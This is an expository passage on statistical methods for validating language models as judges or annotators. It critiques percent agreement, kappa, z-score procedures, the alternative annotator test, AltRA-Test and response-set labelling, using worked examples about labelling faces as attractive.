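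Norman and colleagues also measured how consistently each model repeated its verdicts. Qwen 3 8B scored 0.992 out of 1 on MT-Bench, the highest of the models tested. But when it was given every pair in both orders, it favoured one position about 69 percent of the time. Despite its high consistency, it was not a good judge on JudgeBench, where its kappa was only 0.289.

### Agreement figures in healthcare

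*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 134 studies that used language models to judge medical text and other healthcare material. The median percent agreement with experts was 83 percent in the 13 studies compared on that measure. In the 10 studies compared on kappa, it ranged from 0.59 to 0.88, with a median of 0.78. Subtracting one median from the other would be a mistake, because the two groups contain different studies with different labels.

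One study reported 80 percent agreement and a kappa of 0.59 on the same data. Li and colleagues present this as an example of one rating dominating. But the figures imply chance agreement of 51 percent, about what two evenly split labels would produce. A dominant rating is needed to explain the result only if the study used more than two labels.

In another study in the review, a model matched at least one expert in 83 percent of cases and the majority in 51 percent. Matching at least one person is easy when there are only two labels, because any label is a match whenever the people disagree. If two people agree on 62 percent of faces, a model that chose labels by coin toss would match at least one of them on all of the remaining 38 percent and half of the 62 percent, which is 0.38 + 0.62 × 0.5 = 69 percent of faces.

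### A z-score against human pairs

A more direct approach is to check whether a model could pass for one more human rater. Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, tested 54 models this way. Three experts and each model scored 1,994 answers as wrong, partly right or right by comparing them with a reference answer. The procedure has five steps:

1. Correlate the model's scores with the average of the experts' scores, and reject the model if the correlation is below 0.80.
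2. Calculate kappa between the model and each expert, and average the three values.
3. Calculate kappa for each pair of experts, then take the average and the standard deviation of those three values.
4. Subtract the experts' average from the model's average and divide by the standard deviation. The result is z.
5. Call the model "human-like" if z is between −1 and 1, and "super-consistent" if z is above 1.

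Of the 36 models that passed the correlation step, 23 were human-like and 4 were super-consistent. Han and colleagues leave open whether the super-consistent models are more reliable than a single expert or miss subtleties that lead experts to disagree.

The published z-scores do not quite follow from the formula. The average kappa between experts was 0.801, yet a model with a kappa of 0.780 has a z of −0.04, when it should be well below zero. Han and colleagues explain this by saying that the human average changes with the model in the group, but their formula uses only pairs of people, whose agreement cannot depend on the model.

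The procedure treats the spread among three pairs of people as a good measure of normal human variation. The next table applies the procedure to "attractive" and "unattractive" labels, with a model whose average kappa with three people is 0.18.

| | Similar pairs | Varied pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa for each pair of people | 0.20, 0.25, 0.30 | 0.10, 0.25, 0.40 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Standard deviation | 0.04 | 0.12 |
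| The model's z | −1.7 | −0.6 |
| Result | Not human-like | Human-like |

The model's agreement and the average human agreement don't change between the two columns. The model passes in the second only because some pairs of people agreed much less than others, so a panel with mixed tastes makes the test easier.

The correlation step is unsuitable for attractiveness. If two people's labels correlate at 0.25, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the average of three people a reliability of 0.50. A model that predicted their shared taste perfectly, but nothing about their private tastes, could correlate with that average at no more than √0.50, or 0.71, which is below the 0.80 threshold.

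### The alternative annotator test

Calderon and colleagues compare the model with one person at a time, using the other people as the standard. At least three people label the same items, and 50 to 100 items are often enough. For faces, the test works as follows:

1. Leave out one person, say Anna.
2. For each face, find the share of the other people whose label matches Anna's and the share whose label matches the model's.
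3. Count a win for whichever share is larger. If they are equal, both Anna and the model win.
4. Subtract the model's share of wins from Anna's. Use a t-test to check whether the difference is reliably smaller than an allowance, ε.
5. Repeat this for every person, with a correction for running several tests.
6. The model passes if it succeeds against at least half of the people.

Because a model is cheaper than a person, the allowance lets it pass even if it is somewhat worse. Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts, whose time costs the most.

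With two labels, only the faces on which Anna and the model disagree affect the result. Suppose they disagree on 38 of 100 faces, and two other people both side with Anna on 14 of these, both side with the model on 10 and split on 14. If ties count as wins for both, Anna wins on 90 faces and the model on 86, a difference of 0.04. The model clearly succeeds against Anna with an allowance of 0.2. It does not succeed with an allowance of 0.1, because 100 faces are too few to show that the true difference is below 0.1, but it would with 400 faces and the same proportions.

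The test assumes that the other people's collective opinion is the right standard. Calderon and colleagues prove that the best possible model under this rule always gives the majority label. A model that reproduced Anna's taste perfectly would only tie with her. Passing therefore shows that a model could serve on a panel, but is little evidence that it can predict one person's opinions.

The basic test also doesn't correct for chance. If each person calls 90 percent of faces attractive, a labeller that calls every face attractive will pass easily, because it differs from Anna only on the faces she rejects, and the other people usually call those faces attractive. Calderon and colleagues offer a modified version for imbalanced labels, which a study of attractiveness would need if most of its labels were the same.

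A model can fail the test simply because there is too little data. All six models that Calderon and colleagues tested on MT-Bench failed against every expert, although GPT-4o matched the majority label on 68 percent of comparisons. Each expert had labelled only 82 comparisons on average. In *BenGER*, Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) applied the test to six models that graded German law exams. Two passed on answers written by people, and each succeeded against three of five reviewers. But each reviewer had graded only 7 to 21 answers, and for GPT-5.4-mini, one of the two, the 95 percent interval for the share of reviewers it succeeded against ran from 15 to 95 percent.

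### When different people label different faces

Many datasets have several labels for each item but no group of people who labelled everything. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, adapted the idea to such datasets. They draw a random sample of items with three human labels each, replace one label per item with the model's, and calculate Krippendorff's alpha before and after. They allow alpha to fall by up to a tenth of its original distance from 1. They repeat this several hundred times, and the model passes if alpha stays within this limit in at least 95 percent of the samples.

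Because alpha corrects for chance, a constant labeller gains nothing from lopsided labels. The allowance is generous when people agree little, however. Suppose everyone calls the same share of faces attractive, the average kappa between two people is h and the average kappa between the model and a person is k. Two of the three pairs in each mixed group include the model, so alpha falls from about h to about (h + 2k) / 3. With enough faces, the model passes if

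k > h − 0.15 × (1 − h).

If h is 0.25, roughly the figure for the two CelebA annotators, k needs to be only about 0.14. A model like LLaVA-NeXT, whose kappa with the CelebA label was about 0.18, would pass if it agreed equally well with the people in the test. A model that guessed at random would fail, but in Omar and colleagues' simulations random models began to pass when human agreement was below 0.1. They recommend the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2, which judgements of attractiveness may barely reach.

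About 100 items were often enough in the experiments, though tasks with two labels need more. The test worked well on a set of small photographs of objects with known correct labels. It passed eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, and none of the 36 that were less accurate. This is good evidence that the test works for tasks with a right answer, but it does not show that a model that passes on faces judges attractiveness better than one that fails.

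### When both labels are reasonable

All of these procedures treat a person's label as that person's only acceptable answer. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan et al., 2025) compares two ways of collecting labels. In forced choice, a rater must select one label for each item. With a response set, the rater selects every label that seems reasonable, which can include both "yes" and "no". Forced choice loses information when more than one answer is reasonable.

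For example, suppose a person judges 100 faces. They think 40 can reasonably be called only "attractive", 30 only "unattractive", and the remaining 30 either. If forced to choose, they call 27 of the 30 ambiguous faces attractive out of politeness. One model calls all 30 ambiguous faces attractive but mislabels 8 of the 70 clear cases. Another labels every clear case correctly but calls all 30 ambiguous faces unattractive.

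| | Errs on 8 clear cases | Errs on no clear cases |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the person's forced choice | 89% | 73% |
| Gives a label the person finds reasonable | 92% | 100% |

Percent agreement is higher for the model that makes real mistakes, because it happens to give the polite answer, as the person does, when either answer would do. Kappa calculated from the same forced choices would also be higher for that model. Collecting response sets, which record every label the person finds acceptable, would show which model makes real mistakes, but the share of acceptable labels also needs a baseline. In this example, a model that called every face attractive would give an acceptable label 70 percent of the time.
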